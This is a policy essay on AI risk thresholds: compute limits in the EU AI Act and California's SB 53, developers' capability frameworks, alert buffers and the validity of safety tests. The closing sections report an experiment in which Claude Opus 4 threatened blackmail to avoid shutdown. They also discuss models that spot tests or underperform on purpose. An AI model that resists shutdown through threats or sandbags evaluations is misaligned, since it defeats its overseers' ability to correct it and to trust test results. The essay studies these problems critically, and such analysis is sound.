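In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that combined the 10^26 threshold with a cost limit. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked three academics and policy experts to lead a study. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advised the state to decide what a policy is for before choosing one.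 A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which again defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations and doesn't explain how the number was derived either. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

None of these laws came with a false-alarm rate, a miss rate or a prospective test. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act does contain a testable claim, that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk, but it doesn't specify how strong. Part of that claim would be fairly easy to check, because the recital defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and benchmark scores can show which models meet that definition. The Commission could use this standard to publish a yearly count of the models that the compute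 threshold wrongly included or missed, without waiting for a catastrophe, but the Act doesn't require it to.

The Commission's second, lower threshold, which determines which models count as general-purpose at all, shows how loosely such numbers can be set. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, reports that the Commission's consultation working paper proposed 10^22 operations. Months later, the final guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^23, according to the Commission's summary.

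### Counting the operations

For most language models, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it is trained on. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more per parameter.

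Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the European threshold for systemic risk and 38% of the American threshold for reporting.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Share of the EU line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
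| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion active | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 (2024) | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 379% |

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in all but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, and the rule counts those.

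A second method estimates compute from the hardware used. Meta reports 30.84 million hours of chip time for the largest Llama 3.1. Each chip can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, and Meta's engineers kept the chips running at roughly 40% of that speed. Multiplying the chip time by this reduced speed gives 4.4 × 10^25 operations, about 16% more than the first method. The difference doesn't matter for a model at four times the threshold, but a model estimated at 0.9 × 10^25 by one method could exceed the threshold by the other.

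Deciding which compute to count is harder. Recital 111 counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data along with the main training run. SB 53 counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Two careful teams could therefore reach different totals for a model whose developer used a lot of compute to generate synthetic data. Even so, compute comes closer than most AI indicators to meeting the first vetting criterion, which is that different teams using the same definition get the same value.

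### Errors in both directions

Llama 3.1 is a plausible false alarm for a compute threshold. Meta tested whether the model helped people plan chemical or biological attacks or break into computer systems, and found no significant uplift in either case. Because Meta was testing its own model, the results are weak evidence of safety, but they are more direct evidence than the number of operations used in training.

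Five months later Meta released Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and described its performance as similar to that of the 405-billion-parameter model. The smaller model scored 77.0% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and the larger one scored 73.8%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the smaller model scored 86.0% and the larger one 88.6%. Training the smaller model took about a sixth of the compute, which puts it below the European threshold. The threshold therefore either misses the smaller model, if both have high-impact capabilities, or wrongly flags the larger one, if neither does.

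As training methods improve, more models can reach a given level of capability while staying below a fixed compute threshold. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that pace held, performance that took 10^25 operations to reach in December 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10^23 three years later. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from five to 14 months per halving, but even at 14 months the figure would fall to about 1.7 × 10^24.

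False alarms also increase over time, at least by the Act's own definition. The most advanced models improve every year while the threshold stays fixed, so it covers more and more models that are far from the most advanced. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. This resembles benchmark saturation, except that developers pass the threshold by spending money.

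Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed, can add a lot of skill for little compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, applied it to DeepSeek-V3 to make R1-Zero, whose score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The extra training took about 101,000 hours of chip time, roughly 4% of the 2.8 million used to train the original model. Having R1-Zero answer each question 64 times and taking the most common answer raised the score to 86.7%. This gain required no training, so it adds nothing to the count under either law. The same is true when a user lets a model reason for longer before it answers.

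Much of the compute behind distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, also goes uncounted. DeepSeek distilled R1, the successor to R1-Zero, into a 32-billion-parameter model that scored 72.6% on the same competition. Recital 111 includes the compute used to produce the answers but doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the model that produced them.

These scores show that general capability, which the European threshold is supposed to predict, rose with almost no change in compute. They do not show that any small model is dangerous, and skill at mathematics is not a danger in itself.

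A company that modifies someone else's model poses a similar difficulty. According to Pinsent Masons, a law firm, the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) proposed in 2025 that a modifier should take on the systemic-risk duties if the modification used more than a third of 10^25 operations. The office knew of no modification that large. A company that repeated DeepSeek's reinforcement learning on another developer's model would be far below the limit.

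Compute thresholds can also miss narrow models. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, was trained with about 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold for biological models in the revoked American order and a tenth of the European threshold. Even with much more compute, it would normally fall outside the European rules, because the Commission's guidelines reserve the term "general-purpose" for models that can generate language, images or video. Only the American order set a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, and SB 53 did not replace it.

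### The case for a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds can concede most of this and still value compute because it is easy to measure and known early. A developer has to reserve chips before it starts training, and *Recital 112*, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, cites this upfront allocation as a reason companies can notify the authorities in advance. A model's skills cannot be tested that early because the model does not yet exist. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier system by its performance, as one no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition keeps up with the field, but nobody can apply it to a model until after training.

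Compute also doesn't have to be an accurate indicator of danger if it is only used to select models for closer study, as Koessler and colleagues propose. Suppose a compute threshold catches 90% of dangerous models and half of harmless ones. The models it catches are then tested, and the tests correctly flag 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the two steps together wrongly flag only 5% of harmless models. They miss 19% of dangerous models, because 10% fall below the threshold and are never tested, and the tests miss another 9%. The threshold should therefore be set low enough to miss few dangerous models, since the tests can clear most of the harmless ones it catches.

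By this argument, Europe's threshold of 10^25 is a better filter than California's 10^26. But crossing the European threshold also brings the full set of systemic-risk duties, and the provider of a harmless model keeps those duties unless it persuades the Commission to lift them. California's threshold is higher and its duties are lighter, so false alarms are less of a burden but dangerous models are more likely to be missed. I think the argument holds for a low threshold that leads only to testing, which neither law quite has.

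The compute count also depends on what companies report. In November 2026, several civil society groups wrote to EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including those about compute, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

### Correcting the European threshold

The EU can correct its threshold for one model at a time or for all of them.

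A provider can contest a false alarm from the compute threshold. Under *Article 52*, in the European Commission's edition, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, and it may attach arguments that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the arguments are not well enough substantiated, the Commission rejects them and the provider's duties remain. The absence of systemic risk is difficult to show because capability tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

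The compute threshold can miss a risky model, so the Commission can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The Commission considers criteria such as the size and quality of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months, but only if it gives new reasons.

The Commission can also change the rule itself through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. Under Article 51, it can change the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators, and it must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25, two and a half years after the negotiators chose it.

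No provider appears to have publicly won a rebuttal by late 2026. Outsiders might not hear of a successful rebuttal, because the Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not the arguments for leaving a model off it. The Commission does not appear to have published the list either. Without it, independent researchers cannot check whether the models classified as having systemic risk are the ones that should be.

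### Alerts from the scientific panel

Under the Act, a panel of independent scientists can issue a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. Because an alert can concern a model of any size, it is well suited to correcting cases where the compute threshold misses a capable model that took little compute to train.

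Under *Article 90*, as the European Commission gives it, an alert must contain:

- a contact point at the model's provider;
- the relevant facts and the panel's reasons;
- any other information that the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered itself.

A qualified alert need not contain a probability of harm, a test result or an estimate of how often the suspicions behind such alerts prove wrong. The detailed rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), require a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for an alert, which is 31 votes on a panel of 60. The panel sends the alert over a secure channel and can later correct or withdraw it.

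The Commission then informs the AI Board, which represents the member states, and may demand documents, evaluate the model, ask for safeguards or designate the model as a systemic risk, but it does not have to do any of this. The panel can seek evidence before it votes, but it depends on the Commission to get it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that a third of the panel's members must support a request for information from a provider, and that the AI Office may refuse to pass the request on.

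This body is well designed for independence by the standards of review bodies. Members serve in a personal capacity for two years, publish declarations of interest and may not have conflicts of interest with AI providers. Most are academics, according to the European Commission. One member, Markus Anderljung, co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues.

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could fully enforce them. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that the Commission would rely on the panel's alerts in the meantime. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so for ten of those 12 months there was no panel to raise an alert.

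Since then the Commission has mostly used its ordinary powers. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The AI Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models, and afterwards contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to 23 November, mentions no qualified alert. The panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and other dangers.

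### California's annual review

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to assess, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" still fit the technology and the scientific literature. The department reports its recommendations to the Legislature.

SB 53 also requires the department to consult academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies, and to look at thresholds used elsewhere. The department should prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on the first two criteria. The criteria don't include a low error rate, so the department could recommend keeping 10^26 without estimating how many dangerous models fall below it.

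*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists which companies the law should cover among the choices California still has to make. The first review was not yet due in early December 2026. Its recommendations will not be binding, and the threshold will stay at 10^26 until the Legislature amends the law.

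## Developers' capability thresholds and early-warning tests

The companies that build advanced AI set their own capability thresholds and usually test their own models against them. Unlike a compute threshold, which needs only a count of operations, a capability threshold needs a description of something dangerous that a model might do, and tests that show whether it can. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each publish a safety framework explaining how the company bases thresholds on the harms it fears, tests models against them, and uses the results to decide about release.

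### Which dangers get a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions that a risk must meet before the company tracks it closely:

1. plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from advanced AI to severe harm;
2. measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm;
3. severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars;
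4. net new: nobody could cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with the tools of 2021;
5. instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or could do little to repair it.

Three risks qualified for tracking under OpenAI's framework: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). OpenAI dropped political persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear weapons to a list of "research categories", which it studies but does not yet track.

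Under the second condition, a danger that nobody can measure well gets no threshold, however severe it is. This is partly why a model's ability to survive and spread without human help is on the research list. OpenAI partly makes up for this gap by requiring any model that crosses a threshold for a tracked risk to also have a report on safeguards against the model itself causing harm.

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for "tripwires", capabilities that would oblige a developer to have strong protections in place. A tripwire should correspond to a plausible threat with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The protections should be hard to build, because easy ones don't need an advance commitment. The capability should be one that might emerge fairly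 soon, and its description should be clear enough to guide the design of a test. This last criterion is looser than OpenAI's second condition, because it lets a developer set the threshold before a good test exists.

Karnofsky observed that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them. He did not blame the companies, because thorough research might have taken years while the models kept improving.

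The resulting lists differ. Karnofsky's six tripwires include AI that makes professional persuasion far more cost-effective, a risk OpenAI removed from its own list four months later. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold for harmful manipulation but labels it exploratory. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for persuasion or cyberattacks, though the other two companies track cyberattacks. All three companies consult outside experts, but their frameworks don't require them to publish what those experts thought of a proposed threshold. IASPEI did publish experts' opinions of nominated earthquake precursors.

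### From a threshold to a test

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each tracked risk, "High" and "Critical". A model with "High" capability would make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability would create a new kind of route to severe harm, and it needs adequate safeguards during development as well.

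OpenAI defines both thresholds in words, so its staff choose automated tests as proxies. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score fixed in advance that suggests the model may have reached the capability. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

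The scores go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to draw out the dangerous behaviour. A deep dive can correct a false alarm, but if no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may end its review without one, and a dangerous capability that the automated tests missed may go unnoticed. This is a good reason to set indicative thresholds low, though the framework has no rule for how low.

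OpenAI wants its tests to have "high precision and high recall". Precision is the share of alarms that are real, and recall is the share of dangerous cases that a test catches. These are the right quantities to ask for, but OpenAI's framework gives no target or estimate for either.

Karnofsky's "limit eval" would give early-warning tests a result to predict. It is the hardest test of a capability that a developer could, in principle, run and use for an important decision. For a weapons threshold, the model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. The test would be slow and expensive, but a model that passed it would more or less have the capability. Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were far easier. A model's failure on an easy test is reassuring, but as models improve and start to pass, the developer loses that reassurance and needs a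 harder test.

A limit eval could also show how good a cheaper test is. If the cheaper test is good, a model that fails it will almost certainly fail the limit eval too. A developer could run both on a series of models and measure the cheaper test's miss rate, which is the share of models passing the limit eval that failed the cheaper test. The number of models is again the obstacle, because a handful of passes on the limit eval would give only a loose estimate.

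OpenAI also uses its deep dives partly to validate its automated tests, but its framework doesn't require it to report how often the two give different results.

Some thresholds are too vague to test. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is a model that causes a "generational" improvement in AI models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI defines neither a generational improvement nor "several months", and has no measure for comparing one release with another. It suggests a replacement based on the work of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. OpenAI would halt when an independent body found that a model had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people two months. This definition is much more exact, but someone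 would still have to show that the danger begins near two months rather than at two weeks or two years.

### Astra and the first Critical designation

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

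"Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard because the developer acts before the evidence is conclusive. It produces more false alarms but fewer misses, which is sensible when the feared harm is much greater than the harm from pausing. In this case, OpenAI's further tests supported the alarm, and its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated Astra as the company's first Critical model.

Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. A perfect score can't show how far a model's ability exceeds the benchmark. OpenAI was also concerned about contamination, the possibility that the model might have seen the test material in training. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this version than its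 predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

The expert assessments were better evidence than the benchmark, because the threshold concerns unknown flaws and ExploitBench uses known ones. They came close to what Karnofsky calls a limit eval. Deciding whether the threshold was met still took judgement, because it refers to "many" critical systems and the announcement describes attacks on a browser and an operating system. That judgement seems reasonable to me, but another team could not repeat it from what OpenAI published.

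The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then concluded that they reduced the risk enough to release the model. OpenAI had set the threshold, run the tests, specified the safeguards and judged them sufficient. In August it had promised to work with government agencies and AI safety organizations to test the model's capabilities, but the September announcement does not report their findings. OpenAI also expected, in the 2025 framework, to revise that framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the announcement mentions no revision.

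### Alert thresholds and the safety margin

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. Each is the minimum set of capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm by a route the company has identified. The company also sets a lower alert threshold to warn that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.

The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level, which Google DeepMind calls a safety buffer, has to cover the progress expected between assessments and any amount by which the tests understate the model's capability. If capability rises by *g* points a month, assessments are *t* months apart, and the tests may understate capability by up to *e* points, the alert threshold must be at least *gt* + *e* points below the critical level. For example, if the critical level is 100, capability rises by five points a month,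 assessments come every four months, and the tests may understate capability by up to ten points, the alert threshold should be no higher than 70. If progress doubles, the company should either lower the threshold to 50 or less, or keep it at 70 and test every two months.

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced these "early warning evaluations" and aimed to run them often enough to have notice before a model reached a critical level. Under the current framework, the company can test more often or move its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate. But the framework gives no values for the buffer, the expected progress or the error of the tests. An alert threshold may also depend on expert assessments and other information, so it isn't necessarily a score.

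In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the alert did not stop its release. Google had tested the model's hacking skills on a set of security challenges and judged that it had not reached the critical level. Google thought a later version might reach that level within months, so it began a response plan and sped up its work on safeguards.

Google does not appear to have published any test of whether the margin was wide enough. One alert would be little evidence, but alert thresholds are among the few AI indicators that a developer could test prospectively. An alert is in effect a forecast that a model may reach the critical level before the next assessment, and that assessment shows whether one did. Safeguards don't hide the outcome, because testers can measure a model's capability with the safeguards removed. Google DeepMind could attach a probability and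 a date to each alert and publish the results, as earthquake forecasters do at CSEP. Someone outside the company would also have to judge whether a model had reached the critical level, since Google DeepMind now decides that itself.

The framework also lets the company update the alert threshold as part of its response to an alarm, if the model's risks are acceptable and its capabilities are still far from the critical level. This is reasonable after a false alarm, but a company that simply found the alarm inconvenient would do the same. Outsiders can only tell the difference from a public record of the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change. The alert procedure doesn't require such a record.

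The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, called for a sixfold buffer between the alert and the dangerous level, measured in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer tests after every fourfold increase, a model that barely avoids the alert will be at two-thirds of the dangerous level by the next test, so a sixfold buffer is enough if the tests are accurate. But Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of changes to the policy that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer, because it could not predict one with confidence using its techniques. In October 2024 it replaced the sixfold figure with informal estimates.

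The same revision ended a requirement for Anthropic's board to approve tests in advance. The company said that its most accurate tests changed too often, and that fixed tests might miss new risks or set off alarms well below the level of real concern. Those are real problems, but a developer that chooses its tests later can choose them after seeing some of the results. Developers could reduce this risk by registering each new test shortly before using it, without freezing the whole set for a year.

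By February 2026, Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below its capability threshold for AI research without relying on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

### Who can overrule whom

The three frameworks divide up the decisions as follows.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes thresholds | Its own staff | Not named | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
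| Reviews thresholds | Safety Advisory Group | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" | The board, which consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Decides on release | The chief executive or a delegate | "The appropriate governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Can overrule the decision | The board | Not named | The board and the trust must approve if the case relies heavily on comparison with competitors |
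| Publishes | Tests, results and reasons for major releases, with some redactions | Assessments in model documentation | Risk reports every three to six months, with redactions marked |

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises but cannot block a release. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can decide without it. Only the board can reverse the leadership's decision.

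Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose the company's board. The trust can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff, and they can publish their disagreements. Otherwise, the policy requires an outside review only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and omits information that an outside safety researcher would need to judge the risk. At least 200 employees see the full report.

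Google DeepMind names no office or committee. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the governance section as thin and the framework as still reliant on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. The company "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses a material risk to public safety that safeguards don't address.

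All three companies let competitors' actions affect what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind considers whether similar models are already available with weaker safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not protect a model adequately, but its 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

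Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a careful developer that stops while others continue may leave the world less safe, because the least careful developers then set the pace. This is a serious argument, since a threshold can't prevent a harm that another company's model makes possible anyway. But it weakens the trigger, because even a perfectly accurate test may lead to no delay if a competitor has already released a similar model. If every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others as grounds for not delaying.

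### Grades for twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives each company a score on each criterion, with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

Anthropic received the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a framework would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. Companies could therefore score much higher by adopting measures already in each other's frameworks.

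| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Indicators belong to the last part, where even the best practices fall furthest short. Stelling and colleagues expect a framework to begin with a risk tolerance, their term for a risk threshold. The company then chooses key risk indicators, measurable proxies for the level of risk, and pairs each with a measure of how well its safeguards work. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the paired safeguard measure must also meet a set threshold. The company should justify each pair by modelling how the harm would occur and showing that the safeguards keep the risk below the tolerance.

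Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", with no measurable conditions attached. Without a stated tolerance, a company has no limit from which to derive a threshold, even for a precise indicator. The researchers conclude that companies may be unable to show that they have calibrated their thresholds properly.

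METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives a more favorable picture because it counts the topics that policies cover without grading how well they cover them. All 12 policies cover accountability, nine cover how often to run tests, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven discuss how testers should draw out a model's full capabilities, although the method affects whether two teams testing the same model would get the same result.

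Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a company that tests carefully can still score badly if its commitments are vague. The scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria follow a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the graders. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, which had scored highest. Readers who dispute a score can still check the quotation behind it, while most of the graded companies don't offer comparable support for their own thresholds.

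Vagueness may also help developers legally. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A promise to act "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise to halt at a particular score.

### Checking the tests themselves

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for building better safety tests. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company warned that a score can change with small choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the answers are ordered. It advised developers to report statistical uncertainty, document test settings so others can reproduce a result, and compare AI graders with human experts. It also wanted them to measure both how often a model refuses harmless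 requests and how often it complies with harmful ones.

The advice about graders matters because a grader's errors can outweigh the behaviour it is meant to measure. The MLCommons grader described earlier passed 16.4% of hazardous answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If a share *r* of a model's answers is hazardous, this grader will flag 0.836*r* + 0.379(1 − *r*) of them. A model with 40% of its answers flagged would therefore have a true hazard rate of only about 5%, and a developer that reported the 40% without checking its grader would mostly be reporting the grader's errors. The corrected estimate is also sensitive to small changes in the grader's error rates. If the grader flagged 36% of safe answers instead of 37.9%, the true rate would be about 8%.

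These recommendations would provide error rates for single answers, but not how often a threshold wrongly clears or flags a whole model. Anthropic is also advising developers who mostly test their own products. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that companies still do much of the testing themselves, even as some of them call for independent assessment.

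Outside evaluators have gone further, questioning whether some results apply beyond the laboratory at all. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticized tests for scheming, in which researchers look for a model secretly working against its developers or users. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that the institute thought many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses and control conditions. The institute compared them to the ape-language research of the 1970s, when excited scientists read too much into a few striking episodes.

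In one disputed test, Anthropic researchers gave models access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that he was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair. Much of the press coverage left out that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and repeatedly adjusted the scenario to close off other options. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, defended the approach as a way to teach people what the risks look like.

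Searching hard for a model's worst behaviour is the right way to find out whether it can do something, because capability tests tend to miss things a model can do. But it is a poor way to estimate how often the model will do it in ordinary use. If a release decision depends on that frequency, testing requires a representative sample of situations and a control, such as the same scenario without the threat of shutdown.

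### Models that suspect a test

Even a representative sample may mislead if the model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, accepts that its models may recognize tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model could also deliberately underperform on a dangerous-capability test, whether or not a person instructed it to. OpenAI's framework calls for testing methods that overcome such underperformance or, failing that, a conservative upper estimate of what the model can do.

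A low rate of bad behaviour can be misleading if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer tests a model in a sandbox, an environment meant to confine it, and that the model misbehaves in 3% of scenarios but suspects a test in 95% of them.

A low overall rate of bad behaviour may show little about how a model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test cases and suspects a test in 95% of all cases. If suspicion makes no difference, its rate of bad behaviour in the other 5% is also 3%. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, all the bad behaviour falls within that 5%, and the rate there is 0.03/0.05, or 60%. The overall rate is consistent with both figures and anything between them.

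The 60% is an extreme case, because a model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, or act on that belief. Suspicion can also make a test overstate the danger, if the model treats the sandbox as a game with no real consequences.

Developers could narrow the range by reporting the rate separately for cases in which the model shows no sign of suspicion, but few such cases remain when suspicion is this common. If the model shows suspicion in 95% of 1,000 scenarios, only 50 are left. Even if it behaved well in all 50, its true rate of bad behaviour in such cases could be as high as 6%. The model would probably also have suspected a test in some of those 50 without showing it.

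## Biological weapons thresholds and the trials that tested them

Developers' thresholds for biological weapons depend on the hypothesis that if a model scores high on biology tests, a novice could use its help to do dangerous laboratory work. This is one of the few hypotheses behind AI indicators that researchers have tested by experiment, and a randomized trial did not confirm it.

The hypothesis combines several claims, and a test score is direct evidence for only the first, that the model knows the biology. A novice also has to be able to get correct advice from the model, even about problems the novice can't describe properly, and then follow it by hand. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing, such as recognising by eye when cells are unhealthy. An attacker would also need materials, somewhere to work and the persistence to continue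 after failures.

### From question sets to the laboratory

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, cover most kinds of evidence that developers use. The threshold was the ability to give significant help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, the developer's report on tests of a new model.

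| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Weapons knowledge questions | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% counts as safe, above 80% as dangerous | 83% on one task, 72% on another |
| Expert red-teaming | None; the experts write a report | Substantially more risk at some steps |
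| Planning trial | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times adds significant risk | 2.53 times |

Question sets are the furthest from the feared harm, because they involve neither a novice nor a laboratory. The virology questions come from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set by the nonprofit SecureBio about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. Anthropic's previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had already beaten the experts' average, but Anthropic had judged it safe to release with ordinary safeguards, so by the company's own judgement that result was a false alarm. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, although most of the other tests suggested that it was more capable. Anthropic considered the weapons questions unreliable because people graded the answers.

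In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, as an attacker might, and judge how much its answers would help. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found that Claude still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. Experts can notice things that no fixed question covers, but a second team might reach a different judgement. In the long virology tasks, the model works through a multi-step problem on a computer and gets five attempts.

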